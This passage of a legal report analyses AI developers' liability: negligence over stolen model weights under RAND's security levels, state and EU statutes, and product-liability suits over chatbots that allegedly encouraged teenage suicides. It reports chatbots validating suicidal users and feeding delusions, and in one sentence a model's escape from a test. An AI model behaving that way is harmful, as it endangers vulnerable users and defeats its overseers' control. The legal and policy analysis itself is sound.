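Custom therefore helps the hospital more than the developer. The hospital has strong evidence of breach if the developer did less than its competitors, but a developer that matched them has only some evidence of reasonable care, not a complete defense. A speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, said that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops. Even if every company allowed this, a jury could find it careless, because keeping the weights on guarded servers is a cheap and familiar alternative.

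The words "new and available" also protect the developer, because a precaution that nobody can yet buy or build is not available. Choi's point about cutting-edge research leads to the same result.

Choi suggests that courts might instead judge AI developers as they judge doctors, who are generally liable only for departing from an accepted practice in their profession. If the profession has several schools of thought, a doctor may follow a minority one. He argues that this standard suits a field where methods change quickly and experts disagree, and that it would still hold developers liable for obviously unacceptable practices. The proposal is reasonable for decisions about how to train or test a model but less convincing for storing one. Guarding valuable files is an old problem on which security experts agree much more, and the tug owners might have won under a rule of customary care.

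Voluntary standards fall between custom and law. Kierans and colleagues argue that frameworks such as the US standards agency's *AI Risk Management Framework* already have potential legal weight, because courts can use them to decide what is reasonable. Choi agrees that compliance with a good standard would be persuasive, though not automatic, proof of care. But he finds this framework vague because it leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to "human judgment". A jury could not use it to decide how many people should have had access to a model's weights.

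### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the nonprofit research organization RAND, gives more specific guidance. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from leading AI companies, and describes 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in. It defines five security levels by the attackers that each would probably stop, and each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

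| Level | Attackers it would probably stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, tracking of copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through a copy-resistant interface, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
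| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, eight independent layers |

The levels would help a court match the precautions to the likely thief. A model that can break into hospital networks is attractive to criminal groups, so SL3 is the natural benchmark for the hospital's case. A developer at SL2 would have trouble defending itself if one of its engineers took the files, because SL2 does not cover insiders and RAND considers them one of the biggest risks at that level. A developer that had fully reached SL3 would have a good defense if criminals stole the files. If a foreign intelligence service stole them, the parties would have to argue about whether SL4 was worth its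 cost.

RAND's experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2, differed over details at SL3, and disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 was enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some said a model could not be secure unless access to its weights was cut to something like the low tens of people, while others thought so large a cut unnecessary or infeasible. An accused developer could therefore find respectable experts to defend a failure to meet SL4, but probably not a failure to meet SL2.

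The hospital can focus on the gap the thief used and ask what closing it would have cost. It does not have to challenge the developer's security as a whole because, according to RAND, strength against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere, such as a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure machine.

The levels have limits as evidence. RAND meant its lists of measures to inform a security team's decisions and describes them as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Its estimates also cannot supply the P in Hand's formula, because they are feasibility scores rather than probabilities. The experts rated how feasible each method was for each type of attacker on a scale from 1 to 5, and RAND's researchers took a rough center of their opinions.

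In 2024 RAND also judged that SL5 was not yet possible, so a developer could not have been careless for failing to reach it then. That defense will weaken as the technology develops. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn the level into a standard for AI data centers. It is harder to say whether a developer can be careless for creating or keeping a model that no available security could adequately protect. The burden in Hand's formula would then be the value of the model itself, or the loss from delaying it, and juries have little experience weighing that.

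### What developers have promised

AI companies describe their security in the safety frameworks they publish. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had put more than 100 security controls in place, aimed chiefly at sophisticated attackers outside government. Its security standard did not cover the most sophisticated insiders. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in February 2025, recommended security roughly equal to SL2 on RAND's scale for models that could greatly assist serious cyberattacks, and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research.

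In court, such documents are evidence that the company thought carefully about its risks. They also show which attackers it chose not to guard against, so it cannot claim that a theft by one of them was unforeseeable. A recommendation does not prove that the controls were in place, so the hospital would need the company's internal records to find out. Courts often admit a company's own rules as evidence without treating them as the legal standard, because otherwise a company could protect itself by promising very little.

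### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies its main duties to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, the cybersecurity practices that protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The statute sets no minimum level of security, so a company that describes weak practices and follows them does not violate this provision.

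New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill than California's SB 53. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the New York bill for requiring reasonable cybersecurity protections. The governor signed that version in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* largely copies California's text, including the words about unreleased weights. It is slightly stricter in requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. But it no longer requires reasonable protections, a duty that a jury could have applied almost directly to a theft.

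Both states' laws treat unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their removal, as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so developers do not have to report a theft that hurts no one. The death of the hospital's patient would qualify if the developer connected it with the theft. California lets developers redact their published documents to protect their security, but they must keep the full text for five years. A hospital that sues in time could ask the court to order the developer to disclose it.

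### Article 55 and the European code

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act sets a general standard, requiring providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The preamble mentions accidental leaks and theft, and gives securing model weights as an example of protection.

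Developers of general-purpose AI can show that they comply with the Act by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). Signing the code is voluntary, and companies may prove compliance in other ways, as *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Signatories must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including both insiders and non-state outsiders, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. This is close to SL3 in RAND's terms. Under the code, appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art, which goes beyond what Choi describes as reasonable care in the United States.

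The security commitment exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already free to download. The reasoning resembles Hand's, since stealing the weaker model adds little to the harm a thief can do if he could get a better one for free. The same argument would help a developer in an American court, and it grows stronger as a stolen model ages.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Article 55 |
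|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with Commission enforcement from August 2026 |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general, with an office in the Department of Financial Services taking reports | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
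| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe one occurred | No undue delay; 5 days under the code if weights escape |

The American penalties are small compared with the cost of the hypothetical upgrade. A developer that saved $40 million a year by violating its own framework could pay a $1 million fine and still keep most of the savings, unless the attorney general proved many separate violations. For the largest companies, a fine of 3 percent of worldwide turnover is a much greater threat.

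### Using the statutes in a lawsuit

The hospital cannot sue directly under any of these laws. In California, only the attorney general can seek penalties, and New York's law states that it creates no private right of action. The AI Act contains no claim for damages. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but abandoned it in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note. Victims in Europe therefore have to rely on national law. In Germany, for example, someone who breaks a law intended to protect others can be liable to those it protects, and courts would have to decide whether Article 55 is such a law.

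In the United States, the doctrine of negligence per se sometimes lets a plaintiff rely on a statute without suing under it. If the defendant broke a safety law meant to protect people like the plaintiff from this type of harm, the court may treat the violation as a breach of the duty of care. The usual example is a driver who runs a red light and hits a pedestrian.

SB 53 fits this doctrine poorly. The hospital would have to argue that a developer's failure to follow a framework it wrote itself is the same as running a red light. The frameworks also cover only catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. One death, forty ruined pumps and two weeks of canceled operations fall far short. The hospital could reply that the incident rules apply to a single death,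 but those rules concern reporting, and a late report did not cause the attack.

The hospital has a better chance if it offers the violation as ordinary evidence. Both states' laws preserve people's existing rights and remedies, so neither prevents a jury from hearing that the developer promised to require two people's approval before anyone copied the weights and then ignored that promise. A developer might object that New York bans private lawsuits, but the hospital would be suing for common-law negligence and using the framework only to show what the company knew and could have done. Following the framework would not guarantee that the developer wins, for the same reason that following custom did not save the tug owners.

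The European code might also serve as evidence in American courts. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, describes the code's safety and security chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may indicate wider norms. An American developer that signed the code has accepted that its measures are feasible, which would make it harder to argue to a California jury that protection against insiders was too burdensome.

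### The record of thefts and leaks

Foreseeability and the P in Hand's test both depend partly on past events. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of model weight theft as of December 2025, but models have leaked. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a version of an older model. RAND treats at least one of these leaks, and perhaps both, as the permanent loss of a model that was then among the strongest available.

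In both leaks, the files got out through people or organizations that had received them legitimately, as in Ramakrishnan's example of the compromised tester, and nobody had to break into the developer's servers. A developer that shares its weights today can hardly claim that such a leak is unforeseeable, and checking recipients costs far less than isolating a data center. Neither leak is strong evidence about dangerous models, since nobody has linked either one to a disaster.

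Intruders and insiders have also taken other secrets from AI companies. The *New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and copied details of the company's technology, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI had told its staff but not the public. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the chips and software used in Google's AI supercomputers. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) concludes that technical know-how is harder to contain than weights, since a thief may need only a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Someone who steals know-how must still train a model before using it to attack a hospital, so the danger to third parties is less immediate.

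The absence of confirmed weight thefts is weak evidence that a developer's security was good enough, though a developer would probably cite it. If each of five developers had a 2 percent chance of theft per year, there would be a 74 percent chance of no thefts in three years. At 0.5 percent per year, the chance would be 93 percent. A clean record is likely either way, so a jury could not tell from it whether the developer needed the upgrade. Avis, by contrast, had hundreds of stolen cars a year from which to estimate its risk.

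The clean record may also be incomplete. According to RAND, when investigators find an advanced state-backed hacking group, it has usually been inside its target for years. National security experts also told RAND's researchers that most attacks by the best-equipped states never become public.

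## Product liability for harmful outputs in the United States

A developer can secure its model weights perfectly and still release a chatbot that encourages a depressed teenager to kill himself. Because the company chose to distribute the chatbot and no theft was involved, the family can try suing for product liability as well as negligence. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, have sued OpenAI on both grounds. Their claims cover defective design and failure to warn, according to the legal news service MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*.

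In principle, people harmed by a chatbot's output can bring a product liability claim without proving that the developer was careless. But they must persuade a court that the chatbot is a product and that it is defective, and lawyers disagree about both.

### Three kinds of defect

The law firm Epstein Becker Green defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the product's intended design. The usual example is one cracked bottle among thousands of sound ones. A flaw that every unit shares is normally a design defect, and everyone who uses the same version of a chatbot uses the same weights. A family could still argue that a chatbot that encourages suicide has departed from its intended design, since no developer wants that. The argument is attractive because the jury would not have to weigh the chatbot's benefits.

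A company fails to warn when it knew or should have known of a risk and did not adequately disclose it. A line under the chat box about occasional mistakes hardly warns a parent that the chatbot may deepen a child's despair. It is harder to prove that a better warning would have prevented a suicide, because the user might have ignored any warning. These claims are strongest when the warning would have reached someone else, such as a parent who could have taken the phone away.

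A design defect makes the whole product line unreasonably dangerous, even when people use it as intended. Most of the argument about chatbots concerns this kind of defect, and American courts have two tests for it.

### Two tests for a defective design

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than its ordinary users would expect. Suppose a sixteen-year-old tells a chatbot for weeks that he wants to die, and it agrees that his reasons are good and advises him not to talk to his parents. People who use chatbots for homework expect some wrong dates, but they do not expect a chatbot to encourage suicide. The family can therefore make a simple argument that the design is defective, and the company cannot answer it by showing that the chatbot behaves well in nearly every other conversation.

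The company would try to keep this test from the jury. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court limited it to cases where users' everyday experience is enough to judge the product. A company can argue that only experts can say how a language model should respond to a disturbed user. The test also fits poorly when the victim is not the user, as in the *First County Bank* case, where the user's mother died and her own expectations of ChatGPT are irrelevant.

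The other test weighs risk against utility, much like the Hand test for negligence. Under the California jury instruction that Ramakrishnan quotes, the family must prove that the company distributed the product, that the user was harmed, and that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The company then loses unless it proves that the benefits of the design outweigh the risks. Jurors consider how grave and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible at the time, and what that design's cost and disadvantages would have been. Many other states leave the burden of proof on the plaintiff, who must propose a better design.

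One alternative design is a filter that detects suicidal users and replaces the model's answer with a crisis line's number. In a hypothetical group of a million teenage users, 2,000 are at serious risk. The filter catches 80 percent of them, or 1,600, and wrongly interrupts 1 percent of the others, or 9,980. About six teenagers would see an unneeded message for each one the filter caught, which is acceptable if the message sometimes prevents a death. If the filter instead sent the police to the user's home, about six visits would be needless for each useful one, and a jury might reasonably prefer the original design. The family's lawyers should therefore propose the mildest change that would probably have helped the child.

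The risk-utility test is much the same as the negligence test, and Ramakrishnan doubts that the word "strict" describes it well. He sees the consumer expectations test as more like an inference, in which the court treats a product's failure, if it is bad enough, as conclusive proof that someone was careless.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida issued the first major ruling on a chatbot in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). According to the complaint, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas built a chatbot model at Google, which refused to release it, citing its safety policies. They left in 2021 and founded Character Technologies, whose app, Character.AI, lets people talk to invented characters.

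Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded the app, which was rated for ages 12 and up, in April 2023. He talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, sometimes sexually, and wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the one he had fallen in love with. He withdrew from his family and left his basketball team. His therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and asked the character what would happen if he came home to her right away. The chatbot, in character, asked him to, and he killed himself moments later.

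His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, mainly arguing that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output and that the app was a service. At that stage Conway had to take Garcia's allegations as true.

Conway accepted that courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products. She separated the allegations about what the characters had said about sex and suicide from those about the app's design, which were that it did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report a problem, gave the characters human mannerisms such as stuttering, and did not let users exclude indecent content. She held that the app was a product "so far as" the claims arose from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the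 alleged design defects.

This distinction is less clear than it seems, because even a design feature such as a chatbot's stutter consists of words. Conway seems to have counted choices that the company makes for every conversation as design, but not particular statements. A developer's decision to train a model to agree with its users would then count as design, although it shows up only in what the model writes. But a family that sues over one harmful sentence, and cannot connect it to any such choice, might have no product claim under this ruling.

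Eric Goldman, a law professor who has long opposed suits of this kind, thinks the distinction is nonsense. He argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that design choices are part of a developer's expression. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he argues that product liability covers physical goods, which online services never are.

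Conway also let the negligence claim go ahead. The defendants argued that they had no special relationship with Sewell, and Conway agreed that the mother had cited no authority for one. But she applied the zone-of-risk rule from the anthrax case, because releasing the app to the public had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that the company could control. On failure to warn, the defendants objected that the mother had not described any habit of reading warnings. Conway knew of no authority that required this at the start of a case, and found it enough that the mother said she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the dangers. Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the mother had not been present during the conversations.

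Conway's ruling on Google could affect other model developers. Product liability can reach the maker of a component as well as the maker of the finished product. She found it plausible that Google was a component maker, since it had allegedly contributed technology and the computing services the app depended on. Goldman fears that any company supplying a model for someone else's app could become strictly liable for whatever happens there. Ramakrishnan sees the same problem for hobbyists, who might be liable alongside the model's developer if they build a free app on a published model.

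The parties in *Garcia* agreed to settle in January 2026, before the case reached a jury, and Conway dismissed it, according to The Daily Record's *Google and chatbot start-up Character move to settle teen suicide lawsuits* (2026). The same defendants settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and ABC 17 News reported that the terms were not immediately available. Conway's order remains one trial judge's reading of Florida law on unproven facts. No appeals court reviewed it, and it does not bind any other court.

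### Product or service

Part of the difficulty is that product liability law developed around physical goods such as cars, water heaters and chairs. The third *Restatement* defines a product as tangible personal property, but it also includes other things, such as electricity, that people distribute and use in a similar way. Conway and Ramakrishnan cite rulings in which judges have applied this idea to software with mixed results.

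| Case | Software | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *Brookes v. Lyft*, Florida trial court (2022) | Ride-hailing app that allegedly distracted a driver | Product |
| *Jacobs v. Meta*, California trial court (2023) | Facebook | More like a service, with no ruling on its recommendation algorithms |
| *Social Media Cases*, California trial court (2023) | Social media platforms | Not products, but negligence claims may proceed |
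| *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction*, federal court in California (2023) | Individual features of social media platforms | Some features can support product claims |
| *Ameer v. Lyft*, Missouri appeals court (2025) | Ride-hailing app | Product |

In the two social media rulings of 2023, the state court looked at whole platforms, while the federal court asked which individual features resembled physical goods. Both courts were in the same state and both rulings concerned the same industry, so local law does not explain the difference. *Garcia* follows the federal court's method, which favors plaintiffs because they need only one feature that qualifies as a product.

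The defendants' best support comes from older cases. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), a federal appeals court refused to treat the ideas in video games, films and websites as products after someone who had consumed them killed people. The court treated a cassette as a product, but not the story on it. A chatbot's conversation is closer to the story, although nobody wrote it in advance and it responds to what a particular user types.

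In *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms*, a young woman blamed features such as infinite scroll and autoplay for her addiction and depression. Judge Carolyn Kuhl let a Los Angeles jury treat these features as the company's own conduct, separate from the content that users had posted, and in March 2026 the jury found for the plaintiff. The case was one of the coordinated state cases in which the court had already refused to call the platforms products. Epstein Becker Green calls the verdict a watershed for applying product liability logic to algorithms, but it is better evidence that a jury will hold a company liable for careless design whether or not the platform is legally a product.

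OpenAI also faces a suit that treats ChatGPT as a service. Nippon Life, an insurer, alleges that the chatbot practiced law without a license by helping someone conduct meritless litigation. The law firm Epstein Becker Green considers the service label better for defendants, because the plaintiff must then prove a breach of the duty of care. But the label may not help defendants in cases involving suicidal users. Service providers are judged against others who provide the same service, and some Character.AI characters claimed to be licensed therapists. A jury that compared them with real therapists might set a higher standard than one that asked whether an app was reasonably safe.

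### Sharkey, Ramakrishnan and the jury's attention

Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, is probably the best-known academic defender of product liability for AI. Her 2024 article on the subject starts with AI in medical devices. Critics object that a jury examining a finished product will overlook the people who made it. Sharkey replies that plaintiffs can support a product claim by citing the developer's choices, including how it set up the training, cleaned the data and tested the model.

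The reasons for product liability also favor her position. A California appeals court summarized them in *Loomis v. Amazon* (2021): the defendant can help make the product safe, it may be the only company in the chain of distribution that the injured person can reach, and it can spread the cost of injuries. All three reasons apply to a large chatbot company. A family knows almost nothing about how the company trained the model and would need the company's records to identify a careless decision.

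Ramakrishnan accepts that the developer's choices can be evidence, but he thinks the product label distorts their importance. California's instruction directs jurors to consider an alternative design. This makes sense when the complaint is about a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before each conversation. If the prompt told the model to please the user above all, jurors can imagine a better one. But the developer does not design the weights in that way. Suppose the system prompt was faultless, but the company did too little testing to notice that the model becomes dangerous in very long conversations. Jurors weighing the cost of "an alternative design" would then be deciding indirectly how much testing a careful company would have done, which the negligence instruction has them decide directly.

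Product liability is also harder to apply to online services, because the developer keeps running the model after release and its staff may have to watch for dangerous use. If human monitors ignore repeated alerts about a suicidal user, the company has been careless, but it would be odd to call the model defective.

Ramakrishnan does not think these objections are decisive. He is open to making developers strictly liable for egregious behavior, such as confirming a user's clearly psychotic delusions, but he would prefer to add a malfunction doctrine to negligence. Under that doctrine, if a model behaved in a way that closely resembled a serious wrong, or clearly betrayed legitimate expectations of safety, the family could reach a jury without further proof of carelessness. This would give them most of what the consumer expectations test offers and would also cover models the company never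 sold.

In most current cases the families plead both negligence and product liability, so a jury would hear instructions on both and could find the company negligent even if the discussion of alternative designs confused the jurors. Ramakrishnan's worry becomes more serious if courts or legislators let product liability replace negligence. Sharkey's argument is strongest early in a suit, when the family has chat logs but no internal documents.

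### The free speech defense

The First Amendment limits court judgments as well as legislation. The defendants in *Garcia* argued that it barred every claim, because users have a right to receive the chatbot's words. Judge Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, as a beer seller had asserted the rights of young male customers in an earlier case. But she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech.

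She reasoned that speech expresses something, and that the defendants had not explained how a language model's words do so. They had compared the app to video games, which the Supreme Court has held are protected speech, but had not explained how the two are alike. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which Barrett asked whether a company that leaves decisions about hateful posts to a language model has made any expressive choice of its own.

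Goldman calls this plainly wrong, since speech is words strung together. He thinks the uncertain question is who is speaking, and that the defendants weakened their case by relying on listeners' rights instead of claiming the words as their own. He also faults Conway for passing over *Angelilli v. Activision*, a ruling in Illinois that rejected claims that the game platform Roblox was addictive, partly because expression does not lose protection by being engaging. The free speech organization FIRE, on its page about the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, criticizes her analysis as cursory.

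The critics are probably right that a court would find it hard to say that paragraphs of English are not speech. A developer could still be liable, because the law allows liability for some speech, such as fraud and threats. Courts have usually rejected claims that blame broadcasters and publishers for someone's violence, but those defendants were addressing the public. A chatbot that tells a boy his reasons for dying are good is answering one person who has just confided in it. The free-speech defense is stronger when the chatbot supplied only facts that anyone could look up.

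In suits over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI told a federal court in Florida that chatbots are not liable for criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The widow of one victim, who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, replied that the First Amendment does not shield the company's conduct (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

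### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from liability for what other people post on them. Courts may not treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information that another content provider supplied, so people defamed in other users' Facebook posts generally cannot sue Facebook. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating the information.

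A chatbot company would have a weak defense under Section 230 if it argued that its model only rearranges other people's text from its training data at a user's request. The model composes sentences that nobody has posted, and the company trained it to do so, which makes the company at least partly responsible for them. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, when he said that text generated by AI goes beyond selecting or digesting what others have written. His remark was not a ruling, and courts have said little so far about how Section 230 applies to chatbots. Section 230 was not among the main defenses that Conway recorded in *Garcia*.

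The statute matters more when a person outside the company supplied part of the content. A company may be protected from liability for text that its chatbot quotes word for word from a web page. Users of Character.AI can write and share characters, so the company could blame the author for what a character says. The complaint in *Garcia* anticipated this argument by alleging that such characters depend mainly on the company's own programming and training data.

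The two defenses also conflict, because a company's free speech argument is strongest if the output is its own expression, while its Section 230 argument is strongest if the output is somebody else's. Goldman noticed that relying on listeners' rights let the defendants avoid saying who the publisher was.

### Raine and the other private suits

Raine's parents sued in San Francisco in August 2025. Ramakrishnan reports that OpenAI's answer alleges Raine already had a mental illness. This causation argument would be available under any theory of liability. To prove causation under the California instruction, the family must show that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, not that ChatGPT was the only cause.

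Other families also sued. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate twelve suits against OpenAI in California's state courts and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Coordination lets one judge handle the preliminary questions for all of them. The coordinated cases are officially named the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, but the name does not settle whether ChatGPT is a product. Four more people sued in San Francisco on October 14, 2026, and their lawyers expect those suits to be coordinated with the others.

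One of the new suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, that ChatGPT had led his son to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. In three sessions alone, the words "eudaimonia", an ancient Greek term for living well, and "flourishing" came up 32 times. This would be a hard case under Conway's distinction, since a discussion of Greek ethics looks like pure ideas. The family would have a stronger argument that the model failed to detect that he was a vulnerable child, or kept returning to a theme that was hurting him.

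Some plaintiffs never used the chatbot they are suing over. Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) alleges that a woman's former boyfriend used ChatGPT while stalking her. The complaint lists negligent entrustment first, ahead of negligence and product liability. That claim treats giving him access to ChatGPT like handing car keys to a drunk friend. It depends on what OpenAI knew about this customer, so it does not require the court to call ChatGPT a product. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that in April 2026 a San Francisco judge kept the man's account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give the woman's lawyers his chat logs. OpenAI said it had suspended the account when it first learned of the situation, a day before she sued.

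Victims of violence have sued in larger numbers. *More Suits Filed Blaming ChatGPT In Canada School Shooting* (Field, 2026) reports that survivors of a school shooting in Canada filed 30 more suits in a federal court in California in September 2026. In the Florida State University cases, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. After the plaintiffs amended their complaints, the company again asked for dismissal, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, November 25, 2026). A decision could be the next federal ruling in Florida on whether a chatbot is a product, and the judge is free to disagree with Conway. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT is a product, and none of the private suits against OpenAI appears to have reached a verdict.

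### The suits by the states

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On October 14 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own state's courts. The eight states shared lawyers and large parts of the text of their complaints. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main accusation is that OpenAI promised safety while its product was harmful. The complaints describe a chatbot that encourages suicide and violence, gives dangerous medical advice and feeds delusions. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

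The states are suing under consumer protection law and public nuisance, the doctrine against endangering the community, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). They want civil penalties, damages, the profits from young users who were harmed, and court orders to change how ChatGPT works. This approach avoids most of the disputes that the families face. Consumer protection law covers services as well as goods, so the states don't have to show that ChatGPT is a product. A false advertisement is the company's own statement, so Section 230 doesn't apply and the free speech defense is much weaker. A state can also usually seek penalties for a deceptive claim without proving that it caused a particular death.

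A company that promised nothing about safety would be harder to sue for deception, however dangerous its chatbot, and penalties normally go to the state rather than to bereaved families. Some of the requested orders also reach far beyond OpenAI's advertising. One would restrict its work on models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models share human values.

According to Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT and that no system can be perfect. The company pointed to parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and said it wanted rules for the whole industry, not for one company. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. In a product liability case, such improvements can help the company by showing that it is trying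 to make its product safer, but they can also help the plaintiffs by suggesting that a safer design was feasible. Courts often restrict the use of later repairs as evidence, however.

In November, California sued OpenAI over a different failure, the escape of one of its models from a test in July (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

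### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle by statute whether AI systems are products. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers. Plaintiffs could sue for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, or an unreasonably dangerous condition. The federal attorney general, state attorneys general and injured people could bring cases. Developers could not use their terms of service to waive these rights, and states could keep stronger laws.

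For families like the Raines, the main benefit of the Act would be certainty. They could no longer lose because a judge thinks software is a service, and families in every state would have at least the same basic claim. They would still have to prove a defect and show that it contributed to the death. The Act also could not remove the free speech defense, because the First Amendment binds Congress too. A court that considered a chatbot's words protected speech would have to narrow the Act.

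The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and does not appear to have advanced since. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. In December 2026, the lawyers Taylor, Friedman and Matelis noted in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* that the eight attorneys general had not waited for federal rules on AI.

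## Warranties and contracts for unfit outputs and broken security promises

Most customers affected by a model's failure lose money by acting on a wrong answer and suffer no injury. Product liability does not cover such losses, and the economic loss rule usually bars negligence claims for them, so these customers have to rely on what the developer promised them.

Suppose a furniture importer pays a developer $24,000 a year for online access to a model and uses the model to calculate its federal income tax. Whether the importer can recover the cost of a wrong figure depends on which warranties come with the model and how far the developer has disclaimed them.

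### Express and implied warranties

A statement about the goods is an express warranty if it forms part of the bargain, even if the seller never uses the word "warranty". If a developer advertises that its model calculates corporate tax under current federal rules, that is probably a warranty, but a slogan such as "our smartest model yet" is only sales talk and does not create one.

The implied warranty of merchantability promises that goods are fit for their ordinary purposes. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, it applies only if the seller regularly deals in goods of that kind (Open Casebook, *UCC 2-314, -315 and -714 Implied Warranties, Remedy for Breach of Warranty*). The law professor Stacy-Ann Elvy (2023) notes in *Commercial Law as a Source of Privacy and Cybersecurity Protection* that merchantable goods need not be perfect. Buyers know that general-purpose models make mistakes, so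 one wrong tax figure would hardly breach this warranty. A program sold for preparing tax returns would breach it if the program regularly applied repealed rules.

The warranty of fitness for a particular purpose depends on what the buyer told the seller. If the importer says it needs help with corporate tax and asks which model to buy, and the developer's salesperson recommends one, the developer has reason to know the purpose and that the importer is relying on its advice. A customer who signs up on a website without talking to anyone would struggle to prove that the developer had reason to know either.

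Sellers can disclaim both implied warranties. The Code requires a disclaimer of merchantability to mention it by name and, if written, to be conspicuous. Massachusetts has adopted this rule as *Section 2-316* of its commercial code. Software contracts often put these disclaimers in capital letters to make them conspicuous.

### Is online access a sale of goods?

The Code's warranties cover sales of goods. Courts have mostly treated software as goods, but they developed that rule for programs that customers install on their own computers. In 2013 a federal court in Massachusetts applied it to PC TuneUp, a maintenance program, because its maker had not written it to the customer's specifications. The license's warranty disclaimer failed, according to *Warranty Disclaimer in PC TuneUp’s EULA Fails* (2013), on Eric Goldman's blog.

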